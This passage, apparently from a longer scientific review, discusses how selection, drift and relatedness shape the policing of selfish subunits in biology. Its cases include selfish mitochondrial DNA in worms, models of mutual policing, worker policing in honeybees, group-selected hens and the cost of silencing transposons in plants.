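The left side holds when the gain, s, is large enough for selection among subunits to favour the defection. The right side holds when the harm, ds, is too small for selection among wholes to oppose it. If N_sub is a million, N_whole is 10,000 and the harm equals the gain (d = 1), gains between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ satisfy both conditions. If the harm is ten times the gain, the upper limit falls to 10⁻⁵. At d = 100 the two limits meet. If d is higher, any defection either gains too little to spread by selection or does enough harm for selection among wholes to remove it.

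Whatever the value of d, the harm can't exceed 1/N_whole, which here is one offspring in 10,000. But slight harms can add up. A thousand conflicts that each reduced the number of offspring by one in 20,000 would together reduce it by about 5%. Selection could not remove them one at a time, but a mutation that stopped all of them would have a 5% advantage and could spread quickly. Slight harms therefore favour general forms of policing, such as the machinery cells use to silence many kinds of mobile DNA.

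Renshaw-Whitman expects d to depend on a subunit's influence. It would be about 1 for a subunit that can veto what the whole does, about 1/N_sub for one of many with equal power, and close to zero for one that other subunits can fully replace. He concludes that subunits with more influence must be policed more intensely.

That estimate for equal subunits takes N_sub to be the number of members that share power in one whole. But in the condition itself, N_sub has to be the effective size of the population in which the subunit competes. The two numbers can differ enormously, and the width of the window depends on the effective population size.

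A gene on an ordinary chromosome competes with other versions of the same gene, and each animal carries only two copies. N_sub is then about twice N_whole rather than a hundred times as large, and the window closes at d = 2. The two limits also aren't really separate here, because the gain and the harm both change the frequency of one gene in one population. If a distorter gains 3% from biased transmission and loses 1% through harm to its carriers, it spreads, even though in a population of 10,000 the harm is a hundred times the noise floor. Many of the distorters in Scott and West's model are of this kind. Their persistence depends on whether a suppressor spreads, not on whether the harm is large enough for selection to act on.

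For cells or mitochondria competing inside one body, N_sub may be a million, but the competition ends when the body dies. An advantage of one in a million would need about a million rounds of replication to outweigh chance. If the body lives for only 100 rounds and the mutant starts at half the population, it needs an advantage of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per round for selection to shift its share more than chance does. That is above the upper limit of 10⁻⁴ at d = 1, so no advantage falls within the window. Renshaw-Whitman assumes that subunits and wholes reproduce in step, and notes that this may fail for mitochondria.

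The condition fits best where subunits have a large population of their own that outlasts any one whole, as microbes do when they move between hosts. It covers only defections that selection among subunits favours. A change whose effects are too small for selection to act on at either level can still become common by chance.

### The noise floor and policing

A suppressor has to overcome chance as well as its own cost. If every member of the population suffers a harm h, and silencing it costs c, the suppressor reliably spreads only when

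$$h > c + \frac{1}{N_e}$$

With c = 15% and N_e = 10,000, the required harm is 15.01%, so the noise floor makes almost no difference. If suppression doesn't reduce fitness, the required harm is 0.01%, all of it due to the noise floor. Chance therefore matters most when suppression reduces fitness very little. It also matters more when only some animals suffer the harm. In Veller's model, a driver that reduced the population's average fitness by 2.5% gave a suppressor with no fitness penalty of its own an advantage of only 0.125% per generation. Chance would outweigh that advantage if N_e were below about 800.

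Likewise, selection penalises overly strict policing only if it does enough harm for selection to outweigh chance. Suppose a suppressor silences a harmless element and reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 100,000. In a typical mammal that reduction is too small, so the suppressor can become common by luck and persist.

### Do small populations accumulate parasitic DNA?

If drift overwhelms weak selection, species with a small N_e should accumulate slightly harmful DNA that selection removes in species with a large N_e. Lynch and Conery (2003), in *The Origins of Genome Complexity*, proposed that this explains much of the difference between the compact genomes of bacteria and the large ones of animals and plants. They estimated N_e at more than 100 million in most bacteria and their relatives, 100,000 to a million in invertebrates and 10,000 to 100,000 in vertebrates. Across about 30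 species, N_e multiplied by the mutation rate u accounted for 66% of the variation in genome size, and genomes were larger where N_e·u was lower.

Lynch and Conery also tested the theory against introns. An intron gives mutations more ways to break a gene, because the cell needs at least 10 and perhaps 30 particular DNA letters to cut the intron out of the gene's message correctly. The disadvantage s is therefore at least 10 to 30 times u, the mutation rate per letter. If introns spread only when N_e·s is below 1, they should become common once N_e·u falls below a threshold somewhere between 0.03 and 0.1. Lynch and Conery found the threshold at about 0.015. They considered this reasonably close, since small insertions and deletions also break introns and so lower the predicted value.

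Mobile DNA showed a similar pattern. Species with very small genomes had none, only some with medium-sized genomes had any, and all those with genomes longer than about 100 million DNA letters had every major class. Single-celled eukaryotes are estimated to have no copy-and-paste elements when their effective population size (N_e) exceeds about 70 million, and no cut-and-paste elements when it exceeds about 20 million.

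The main objection is that related species inherit both their genome size and much of their way of life from common ancestors, so 30 species don't provide 30 independent tests. Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland reanalysed the data with a correction for shared ancestry in *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?* and found little support for the relationship. Lynch disputed their methods, and Whitney, Boussau and colleagues (2011) defended them with further analyses in *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*.

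Better data have since supported the critics. Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that N_e explained 53% of the variation in genome size among animals and plants before they corrected for ancestry, and 2% afterwards. Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, studied 807 species of birds, mammals, fish, insects and molluscs. They measured long-term drift by the rate at which each lineage had accumulated DNA changes that alter proteins, relative to changes that don't. Species with more mobile DNA had larger genomes, but the study found no sign that stronger drift had led to more mobile DNA across animals. *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* likewise found selection about as effective in species with very large genomes as in their relatives with smaller ones.

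These studies undermine genome size as evidence that the noise floor determines how much parasitic DNA an animal tolerates. They don't settle what happened when complex cells first evolved. If population size fell and genomes grew together only once or twice, correcting for ancestry leaves very few independent cases to analyse, and comparisons among living animals may not reveal the cause.

Bendich and Rogers (2025), in *The biological and evolutionary consequences of competition between DNA sequences*, propose instead that genomes differ in size because species differ in their defences against mobile DNA. They count introns as mobile DNA too, because all 213 introns they examined in earlier work had short repeated sequences near their ends, like those that mobile elements leave when they insert themselves. On their account, a bloated genome is a sign of weak defences, and the harm need not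 be too small for selection to act on.

Slightly harmful mutations in proteins provide better evidence for the noise floor. Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that such mutations made up a larger share of genetic diversity in species with a smaller N_e, after allowing for differences between sexual and asexual species. The evidence on introns is mixed. *Multivariate analysis of genomic variables, effective population size, and mutation rate* found a relationship between N_e·u and the number of introns after correcting for ancestry, but none in the uncorrected data.

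### Harm with a threshold

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell engulfed. They still have some of their own DNA, and a cell contains hundreds to thousands of copies of it. When some copies have a damaging mutation, the normal copies can usually make enough of the missing product for the whole cell. The cell's energy supply suffers only when the mutant share passes a threshold.

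This threshold is 80–90% of copies for two common disease-causing mutations that each change a single DNA letter, according to *Mitochondrial DNA mutations in ageing and cancer*. It is about 60% for large deletions. *Development and characterization of cell models harbouring mtDNA deletions* reports measurements on cell lines with mitochondria from two patients with Pearson syndrome, a disease that such deletions cause. An enzyme complex needed for respiration worked normally in cells with fewer than 50% deleted copies, but its quantity and activity were significantly lower in cells with 60% or more.

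In the persistence condition, harm increases steadily with the subunit's gain. In mitochondrial DNA, the harm d is close to zero until the share of mutant copies reaches a threshold, and large above it, much as Renshaw-Whitman expects when subunits can replace one another. A mutant that replicates slightly faster than normal copies can therefore go from 1% to 50% of a cell's mitochondrial DNA without doing enough harm for selection among cells to act on, and most copies are mutants by the time the harm appears.

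Cell division partly exposes the mutants to selection, because each dividing cell distributes its mitochondrial DNA at random. Some daughter cells receive more mutant copies than others and may cross the threshold. *Origins of tissue and cell-type specificity in mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) disease* describes how muscle from patients is often a mix of healthy and failing fibres, and how the patient becomes weak only when enough fibres fail. The tissue therefore has its own threshold, in addition to the one in each cell.

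Selection among the copies inside one cell is difficult for a different reason. *Friend turned foe* points out that when mutants reduce a cell's energy supply, the shortage may affect every copy, mutant or normal. A cell that responded only to the shortage could not tell which copies caused it.

### A selfish mitochondrial genome in worms

Some mutant mitochondrial genomes spread inside their hosts even though they do measurable harm. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* (Gitschlag, Tate and Patel, 2020) studies one in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A deletion removed four of its protein-coding genes and seven other genes that mitochondria need to build proteins. Worms that carry this genome respire less, have fewer offspring and develop more slowly.

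To measure selection inside worms, Gitschlag and colleagues followed 30 lineages from parent to offspring, keeping them apart so that the worms could not compete. Embryos had a smaller share of mutant copies than their parents, but the share rose as they grew, and by adulthood it was on average larger than their parents'. The increase was smaller when the parent had a high share, and it faded out at around 75–80%. The mutants may run out of the resources they need to replicate, or the worm may destroy its worst-performing mitochondria. Earlier studies support the second explanation, as they found a higher mutant share in worms lacking a gene involved in this destruction.

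To measure selection among worms, Gitschlag and colleagues put carriers and normal worms on the same plates in eight populations for ten generations. Carriers became rarer in all eight. In control populations where every worm was a carrier, the mutant share stayed near 60%, and the researchers propose that the two levels of selection balance there. Since carriers declined in every population that included normal worms, such a balance may be stable only where normal worms are absent.

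Food supply affected selection at both levels. When worms were fed a hundredth of the usual quantity of bacteria, the mutant share no longer rose as they grew. The mutant's advantage inside worms also depended on DAF-16, a protein that switches on genes for coping with stress. Scarce food made the mutant decline faster in competition with normal worms when the worms carrying it lacked DAF-16, but made no significant difference when they had the protein. A worm's ability to cope with hardship can therefore weaken selection against a harmful subunit, so how much harm selection can act on depends on the environment and the whole as well as on the subunit.

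An even higher mutant share evolved in a mutation accumulation experiment. In such experiments, researchers typically breed each line from very few animals, so selection among them is weak. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) describes a deletion that reached 90% of the copies within cells while significantly reducing the worms' fitness. This fits the right-hand side of the persistence condition, since much greater harm can persist when N_whole is very small.

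### Cancer after reproduction

A cancer begins when mutations let a cell escape the controls on its division. Its descendants multiply at the expense of the body. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) note in *Multicellularity in animals* that these cells, which they call "short-sighted" cheats, almost always die with the body. Each cancer starts afresh, so it can't build up complex adaptations over many generations as a distorter can, while the body's defences do evolve from one generation to the next. A few cancers that pass between animals, including those of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, escape this limit, and some have adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences.

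How strongly selection favours a defence depends on the age at which the cancer would strike. Suppose a cancer kills one animal in 20, but only after the animal has had 99.9% of the offspring it would otherwise have had. The average loss of fitness is 0.05 × 0.001, or one offspring in 20,000. In a species with an effective population size (N_e) of 20,000, such as humans, that is right at the threshold below which random drift outweighs selection. If the cancer killed the same number of animals before they had any offspring, the loss would be 5%, a thousand times as large.

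In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) argues that bodies suppress cheating by their cells just strongly enough, and for just long enough, to reach reproductive age in working order. Howe and colleagues add that defences use energy that could go to growth, reproduction or fighting infection, so they expect bodies to have adapted to how likely different tumours are, how much harm they do and what the body gives up to prevent them. A defence that worked only in old age, such as a tumour-suppressor gene that became active then, would bring little benefit to offset any drawbacks.

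Most human cancers appear late in life, but this is only limited evidence that selection against cancer weakens with age. Many cancers require several mutations in the same line of cells, and those take time to accumulate, so cancer would become more common with age even if selection were equally strong at every age. Selection in humans also continues to some extent after fertility ends, because older people can help their children and grandchildren survive. A better test would be whether defences against cancer last longer in species that go on reproducing for longer, after allowing for body size and mutation rate.

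A fatal cancer late in life does great harm to function but little to fitness, so the claim about policing has to refer to fitness.

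## How policing evolves among members of a group

A suppressor gene and the distorter it silences are in the same animal, so both lose out if that animal has fewer offspring. Members of a group, by contrast, reproduce separately. A member that polices its neighbours bears the burden alone, while the whole group shares any benefit. Policing can still benefit that member in two ways. It may increase the group's output, including the member's own share, or it may shift reproduction from rivals to the member and its close relatives. If policing spreads mainly by shifting reproduction, groups will police some competition that does them no harm and tolerate some that does.

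### Frank's model of mutual policing

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank modelled policing that pays through the group's output. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, starts with a group that lives off a shared resource, such as a pasture, and has no police. Each member competes with intensity z, and the average intensity in its group is z̄. A member's fitness is

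$$w = \frac{z}{\bar{z}}\,(1-\bar{z})$$

The fraction is the member's share of the resource. An animal that competes 20% harder than average gets a share 20% larger than average. The second factor is the yield of the resource, which falls as competition increases. For example, animals that compete for grass overgraze it.

Relatedness limits the competition. In this model, r is a member's relatedness to its whole group, itself included, so a group of N strangers has r = 1/N rather than zero, and a group of five full siblings has r = 0.6. If a gene makes its carrier compete harder by a small amount x, the group's average rises by about rx, because relatives often carry the gene too. The carrier's share then grows by a proportion (1 − r)x/z, and the yield shrinks by a proportion rx/(1 − z). The two effects cancel out at

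$$z^* = 1 - r$$

The yield is then r, compared with 1 for a fully restrained group. A clone loses nothing to competition, while a group of ten strangers loses 90%. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, adds that r doesn't have to come from shared genes, since anything that makes members behave like their companions has the same effect.

Policing is a second trait, a, with an average of ā in the group. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes fitness as

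$$w = (1 - ca - dz)\left[\bar{a} + (1-\bar{a})\frac{z}{\bar{z}}\right]\left[1 - (1-\bar{a})\bar{z}\right]$$

The first bracket is what a member has left after subtracting c for each unit of policing and d for each unit of competing. The second is its share of the resource. Policing ensures that members divide a fraction ā equally, and they compete for the rest. The third is the yield, which is reduced only by competition that policing does not suppress.

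Suppose that competing costs nothing (d = 0) and that a rare mutant invests a small amount δ in policing, in a population that has none. Average policing in its group rises by rδ, and its fitness changes from r to

$$r\,(1 - c\delta)\left[1 + \delta(1-r)\right]$$

For small δ, this is an increase if c < 1 − r. The table shows a mutant with δ = 0.1 when policing costs c = 0.5.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
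|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness without policing | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Yield without policing | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Average policing in the mutant's group | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Yield in the mutant's group | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| Mutant's fitness after paying for policing | 0.205 | 0.593 |
| Outcome | Policing spreads | Policing dies out |

Policing therefore spreads more easily in groups of low relatedness, which surprised Frank. The closely related group gains more yield from the mutation because more of its members carry it, but the less related group gains more in proportion (8% compared with 4%) because competition had kept its yield so low.

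Once policing can spread, selection drives it up towards a = 1, where every member has a fitness of 1 − c. This exceeds r exactly when c < 1 − r, so in this simple version policing spreads only if the members end up better off. Competitiveness also rises, because a member has to compete harder to gain anything despite the policing. It approaches (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], which is 8 for r = 0.2 and c = 0.5, ten times the level without policing. Any level above 1 would destroy an unpoliced group. Frank compares such members to deep-sea fish, which explode at the surface. If competing itself lowers a member's fitness, competitiveness stays lower and policing often settles at an intermediate level.

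This model supports the claim that selection does not penalise harmless competition. If the yield stays the same however hard the members compete, the third bracket drops out of the equation. Equally competitive members already get equal shares, so policing brings them no benefit and reduces their fitness through c. As in Scott and West's model of the genome, the penalty on strict policing depends on that reduction.

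But when competitors are unequal, the weaker ones may gain from policing even if competition doesn't affect the yield, as in the earlier example of restrained members and grabbers.

### When the reward comes later

Animals also police the microbes and other symbionts that live inside them. Symbionts may compete to reach the parts of the host from which they can infect new hosts, and their movements can disrupt the host's development. A host that blocks those movements benefits immediately. If the competition does the host no harm, blocking it has no immediate benefit, but over many generations it might lead the symbionts to compete less and help the host more. Frank expects hosts to evolve control over harmless competition only if groups of hosts compete strongly with one another for long enough to gain this delayed benefit.

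Frank also models ostracism, in which the police have to wait for their reward. Members interact in two periods, and after the first, cooperators can pay to expel selfish members. Expulsion comes too late to improve the first period, but it leaves a more cooperative group for the second. If cooperation reduces fitness by a proportion e, and the second period counts K times as much as the first, policing begins to spread when

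$$c < \frac{K(e-r)}{1-e}$$

With K = 1 and e = 0.3, policing can spread only if its cost is at most about 0.29 for r = 0.1, or 0.07 for r = 0.25. Within a group, a cooperator that leaves the expelling to others does better than the police. The police make up for this only because groups with more police are more productive later.

### Stronger members do more of the policing

Members of real groups differ in strength. Frank extends the model by giving some members more resources than others, through luck rather than through their genes. As long as the differences are small, everybody invests equally in competing, and member j invests in policing

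$$a_j = a^* + \frac{\alpha_j}{c}$$

where a* is the average and α_j is the amount by which the member's resources differ from the average of 1. Suppose that c = 0.1, a* = 0.75, and half the members have 7.5% more resources than average while the rest have 7.5% less. The stronger half invest 1.5 in policing and the weaker half invest nothing. Everybody then has 0.925 left (before the cost of competing), because the stronger members have spent their entire surplus on policing. The cheaper policing is, the more of it a small surplus buys. At c = 0.5, the same differences would shift a member's investment by only 0.15. Frank obtained this result numerically. For larger differences he conjectures, without a formal proof, that members below some level of resources don't police at all.

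In the model, strong members police and end up no better off than weak ones. Outside the model they may have more to gain, since dominant animals often produce most of the group's young. Frank says the strong take over policing partly for this reason and partly because they can control others more easily. Policing by a dominant animal may therefore protect its own offspring more than the group's output. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), who studied pigtailed macaques, define policing as "impartial monitoring and attempted control" by third parties. This definition would exclude an animal that intervenes only to protect its own share.

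### Full siblings and half-siblings

Frank's result seems to conflict with a basic idea about cooperation, that animals sacrifice more readily to help relatives. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, looked for the source of the conflict by using Frank's fitness equation in a population-genetic model, which tracks how common different versions of genes become. The groups were families of full siblings (r = 1/2) or half-siblings (r = 1/4), and one gene affected competitiveness and another policing.

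They calculated selection among families and within them separately. Within a family, selection always works against costly policing, because all the siblings share the benefit and only the police pay. Among families, selection favours policing if competition does enough damage. It does so about twice as strongly for full siblings, whose families differ more from one another. If competition is equally intense in both kinds of family, policing therefore spreads more easily among the closer relatives. In families without any policing, it begins to spread when

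$$c < \frac{rz}{1-z}$$

Here z is also the share of the family's output that competition destroys.

| Output lost to competition | Highest cost for full siblings | Highest cost for half-siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

In every row, policing can evolve at a higher cost among full siblings than among half-siblings. But competition evolves only to the 50% level among full siblings, compared with 75% among half-siblings, so the cost limits that apply in practice are 0.50 for full siblings and 0.75 for half-siblings, as in Frank's model. Low relatedness makes policing less beneficial at any given level of competition, but it also lets competition become so destructive that policing evolves anyway.

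Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing, like altruism, evolves through kin selection and is not an alternative to it. Frank had called the repression of competition a second major force alongside kin selection, but the two approaches make the same long-run predictions.

The formula also gives the amount of harm that families tolerate. If c = 0.1, half-siblings begin to police when competition destroys more than 29% of their output, and full siblings when it destroys more than 17%. A little policing would benefit the family as a whole once competition destroys more than about 9%. Between 9% and 29%, half-siblings tolerate a conflict that would be worth stopping, because each individual that policed would bear the full burden of policing, while its genes would receive only part of the benefit. This counts against the claim that selection suppresses whatever harms the whole.

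Populations may also take a very long time to reach the predicted level of policing. Brandvain and Wade found many stable mixtures in which police coexist with free-riders, or strong competitors with weaker ones. New mutations can shift these mixtures towards Frank's prediction, but mutations in competition and policing must occur in the right order. The number of generations this takes is on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate, or ten billion for a rate of one in 100,000. Brandvain and Wade therefore expect species, and even populations of one species, to differ in how much they police. A group with more or less policing than seems worthwhile may not have had the mutations that would correct it.

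### Why honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs

In 1989 the biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in experiments that honeybee workers can tell eggs laid by other workers from those laid by the queen, and that they remove the workers' eggs. An explanation based on relatedness already existed, and it doesn't require the eggs to harm the colony.

A male bee has no father, so all his genes come from his mother. Relatedness here is the chance that a gene taken at random from him is also in a particular worker through common descent. This chance is 1 for the worker's own son. It is 1/2 for the queen's son, because the queen has two copies of each gene and passed one of them to the worker.

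For another worker's son, it depends on how many males the queen mated with. Half of his genes came from the queen, by way of his mother, and the policing worker has each of those with a chance of 1/2. The other half came from his mother's father. A father has only one copy of each gene and gives it to all his daughters, so the policing worker has these genes if she has the same father, and otherwise not. If the chance that two workers share a father is 1/n, the total is

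$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

When the queen's effective number of mates, n, is above 2, workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons. Each worker then gains both by laying her own eggs and by destroying other workers' eggs.

This comparison assumes that each worker's son replaces exactly one of the queen's. Frank allows for other rates of replacement. Policing spreads if the number of queen's sons lost for each worker's son, multiplied by 1/2, exceeds a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons.

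| Effective number of mates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to the queen's sons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relatedness to other workers' sons | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Queen's sons lost per worker's son above which policing spreads | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

When a worker's son replaces a queen's son, the colony still produces the same number of males, so the competition is harmless by that measure. The threshold in the last row is 1 only when the queen has two effective mates, whereas it would be 1 for every colony if policing depended only on harm.

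If a queen has ten effective mates and ten worker-laid eggs would displace only seven of her sons, leaving the eggs alone would give the colony three more males. But weighted by relatedness, the seven brothers are worth 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 to a worker and the ten nephews only 10 × 0.3 = 3, so selection favours destroying the eggs. If the queen has one mate and ten worker-laid eggs would displace 14 of her sons, leaving the eggs alone would give the colony four fewer males. But the ten nephews are worth 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 to a worker and the 14 brothers only 14 × 0.5 = 7, so selection doesn't favour policing. Relatedness can thus lead workers to police competition that increases the colony's output and tolerate competition that reduces it.

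These examples count only males and leave out any losses from policing. A worker that lays eggs may also do less for the colony, which would add to the harm from her laying, and police sometimes destroy the queen's eggs by mistake.

The evidence from different species broadly fits the relatedness theory. Frank reports that workers sometimes produce many of the males in species whose queens mate once, but rarely do in species whose queens mate with several males. Honeybee queens mate many times. Brandvain and Wade cite wasp data, including a 2006 comparative analysis by Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks, in which policing was most common where relatedness was lowest.

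More policing at low relatedness is weaker evidence of why workers police than it looks, because Frank's model of mutual policing also predicts it. When a queen has mated with many males, workers might police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, or because competition among workers would do more damage. Two details point towards relatedness. Honeybee workers remove other workers' eggs in particular, which the relatedness theory predicts and a model of general restraint does not. The theory also predicts that selection starts to favour policing when the queen has more than two effective mates, even if workers' reproduction doesn't reduce the colony's output.

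Frank concludes that worker policing "has no direct effect on group efficiency". Workers that can no longer reproduce might put more effort into the colony, but he noted in 2003 that nobody had yet demonstrated this. Bourke gives policing a larger role in the long run, arguing that it helps keep colonies stable and that this stability made it easier for some species to evolve large differences between queens and workers and among workers. Policing may therefore have benefited colonies even if it first spread because individual workers gained from it.

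### Policing among clones

Clonal ants let researchers separate the effect of relatedness on policing from that of colony output. In *Platythyrea punctata*, workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so the members of a colony can be genetically identical. A worker is then equally related to all her nestmates' offspring, and gains nothing in relatedness by shifting reproduction from one nestmate to another. Hartmann and colleagues reported in 2003 that the workers nevertheless police one another's reproduction.

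In 2013, Teseo and colleagues described a similar case in a clonal ant whose colonies alternate between laying eggs and caring for larvae. Workers attack nestmates that lay eggs out of step with this cycle. Such laying may disrupt a schedule the whole colony depends on. In both species, the natural explanation is that uncontrolled reproduction makes the colony less productive.

Frank's model of mutual policing doesn't predict this behaviour. With r = 1, competitiveness evolves to zero, so policing has nothing to suppress and can't spread if it reduces the policing ant's fitness at all. However, the model assumes that ants reproduce too much only when they benefit from it. A clonal ant that lays at the wrong time may be responding badly to the signals that normally stop her from laying. Policing her would then correct a fault rather than settle a conflict of interests.

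The clonal ants therefore show that policing can persist without any difference in relatedness, probably because it protects the colony's output. They are weaker evidence that policing *originated* for that reason, because these species descend from sexually reproducing ants and may have inherited some of the behaviour from ancestors whose workers had conflicting interests. Measuring the output of clonal colonies with and without policing would help to show whether it still benefits the colony.

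### Hens bred by the cage

William Muir, an animal geneticist, directly tested selection on groups with hens. Hens in shared cages may injure or kill one another, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who chooses the individual hens that lay the most eggs may therefore choose some that did well by harming their cage-mates.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes an experiment with White Leghorns that Muir began in 1982. He housed each group of hens with the same father in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole group for breeding. For comparison, an unselected line with about as many breeders lived in single-bird cages.

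| Selected line, in group cages | Earlier in the experiment | Later in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% (generation 6) |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens died no more often in group cages than the unselected hens did alone (9.1%). Muir inferred that trimming their beaks would not reduce deaths further. Most of the increase in egg production came from longer survival, since days survived doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by about 30%. The eggs did not get heavier.

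Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, sooner than Muir expected. Because the unselected hens lived alone, comparison with them can't show how much deaths in group cages might have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in the birds' care. A later comparison of behaviour, with both lines in the same kinds of cage, is more informative about this.

Craig and Muir (1996) made that comparison after seven generations of selection, using the selected line, the unselected line it came from and a commercial strain. Each stock occupied 48 cages of 12 hens and 48 sets of four single-bird cages, and all the birds had intact beaks. In the 12-hen cages, the selected hens performed fewer agonistic acts (threats, attacks and submissive responses) than the unselected hens, and both performed fewer than the commercial strain. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996), from the same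 project, report that the selected line also lost fewer feathers in group cages, which fits with less pecking.

Selection reduced the birds' aggression where it would have lowered a family's chance of breeding, but not in contests that had no bearing on the cage's output. When Craig and Muir put hens together in pairs, the selected and unselected lines did not differ. Selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them in contests between the lines. The two lines were usually similarly fearful.

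This would be expected if selection on groups removes harmful competition and leaves other competition alone. The match is not exact, because Craig and Muir counted agonistic acts but did not measure the harm each one did, so they could not show that the hens gave up only the damaging kinds. The increase in male aggression also does not show that selection favoured it, because the males lived in single cages and a line with a limited number of breeders can change by chance.

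The hens also became less aggressive without policing. Muir selected or rejected whole families together, so the future of a hen's line depended on her cage-mates' survival and egg production, and she gained little by harming them. In a honeybee colony, a worker's genes can gain at the expense of other workers' sons even if the colony produces no more males, and policing evolves because of that gain. Muir's hens and the clonal ants fit the claim much better than honeybees do, because they have little or nothing to gain from redistributing reproduction within their groups.

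## What strict policing costs

Scott and West's model and Frank's both penalise strict policing only because the modellers assume that it reduces fitness, by an amount they choose. Whether selection penalises over-strict policing in real organisms depends on how large the reduction is.

Policing can reduce fitness in three ways. It uses energy and materials, as when a cell makes the proteins that silence mobile DNA. It can hit the wrong target, as when a worker bee destroys one of the queen's eggs. It can also hit the right target and damage something next to it, as when a cell shuts down a mobile element and makes a useful neighbouring gene less active. (Policing might also remove variation that would have been useful later, but that needs a different kind of evidence.)

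### Why the best level can fall short of complete policing

A simple formula, with made-up numbers, shows how a cost can make incomplete policing the best option. Let a be the effort a whole puts into policing, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let its fitness be

$$W(a) = 1 - h(1-a)^2 - ca$$

Here h is the fitness lost to the conflict when nothing restrains it, and c is the fitness lost to complete policing. Because the remaining conflict is squared, policing has diminishing returns. The first half of the effort removes three quarters of the harm, and the second half removes only the last quarter. Fitness is highest where a little more effort would cost exactly as much as it saved, which is where 2h(1 − a) = c. The best level is therefore

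$$a^* = 1 - \frac{c}{2h}$$

With h = 0.2 and c = 0.1, it is 0.75.

| Policing effort | Lost to the conflict | Lost to policing | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 0.900 |
| 0.75 | 1.25% | 7.5% | 0.9125 |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0.900 |

Going from 0.75 to complete policing would save the last 1.25% but use up 2.5%. Complete policing is still much better than none, so a whole that polices too strictly may lose far less than one that doesn't police at all. At the same c, policing isn't worthwhile at all if h is below 0.05, because even the first bit of effort then uses up more than it saves.

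The intermediate optimum depends on the diminishing returns. If the harm fell in a straight line, as h(1 − a), complete policing would be best whenever h exceeded c, and no policing would be best otherwise. Scott and West's model has a similar all-or-nothing rule, since a suppressor spreads only if c_sup is below c_trait. For selection to favour stopping partway, the last bit of policing has to prevent less harm than the first or cost more. It may well cost more if police can catch the last few cheats only by acting on weaker evidence, which leads to more mistakes.

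### Running the machinery

Of the three burdens, maintaining any policing at all is the hardest to quantify. Aktipis argues that larger cooperative systems need increasingly sophisticated and resource-intensive ways to suppress cheating, with several layers of checks that back one another up. In animal bodies, for example, only a subset of stem-like cells can keep dividing, and Aktipis considers this restriction largely a protection against cancer. It presumably also limits how fast a body can repair itself, although that effect is hard to isolate from the others of building a body this way.

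Bendich and Rogers say that bacteria, unlike complex cells, need relatively few genes and little energy and carbon to defend themselves against mobile DNA. Yet genes and regulatory DNA fill almost the whole of a bacterial genome, while parasitic DNA can fill most of the genome in animals and plants. If they are right, the organisms with the least parasitic DNA also use few resources to keep it out. Their judgement is qualitative, but it doesn't support the idea that policing stays lax because of the resources needed to run it.

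### Genes next to a silenced element

Cells silence a mobile element by attaching chemical marks to its DNA, or to the proteins around which the DNA is wound. The marks keep the cell from reading the element, so the element can't make what it needs to move. But the marks can also spread to neighbouring genes that the cell needs. According to Choi and Lee (2020), in *Double-edged sword*, evolutionary biologists spent fifty years studying the direct harm that mobile elements do, such as breaking genes, before evidence accumulated that silencing them also does harm.

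Hollister and Gaut (2009), in *Epigenetic silencing of transposable elements*, looked for this damage in the plant thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*). They sorted 5,546 mobile elements by whether the DNA carried methylation, the mark that plants use for silencing. Genes whose nearest element was methylated were typically a quarter as active as genes whose nearest element was not. Genes with more methylated elements around them were less active, even after Hollister and Gaut allowed for the gene's position on the chromosome, but the number of unmethylated elements made no difference.

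Hollister and Gaut then looked for signs of selection by checking which of 621 insertions each of 48 plants carried. Selection keeps harmful insertions rare, so they compared the insertions' frequencies with those of mutations that don't alter any protein and should be nearly harmless. Methylated elements within 1,500 DNA letters of a gene were rarer than those mutations, but unmethylated elements and methylated elements farther from genes were not. Only 38 of the distant methylated elements varied among the plants. But when Hollister and Gaut drew random samples of 38 from the nearby elements, more than 90% of the samples showed the difference, so the small sample probably doesn't explain its absence among the distant elements.

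The ages of the elements fit the same explanation. Thale cress shares some of its insertions with a closely related species, which makes them more than five million years old. The older methylated elements lie a median of about 7,000 letters from the nearest gene, compared with 1,900 for the younger ones, as if selection had gradually removed those too close to genes. Unmethylated elements between genes showed no such shift.

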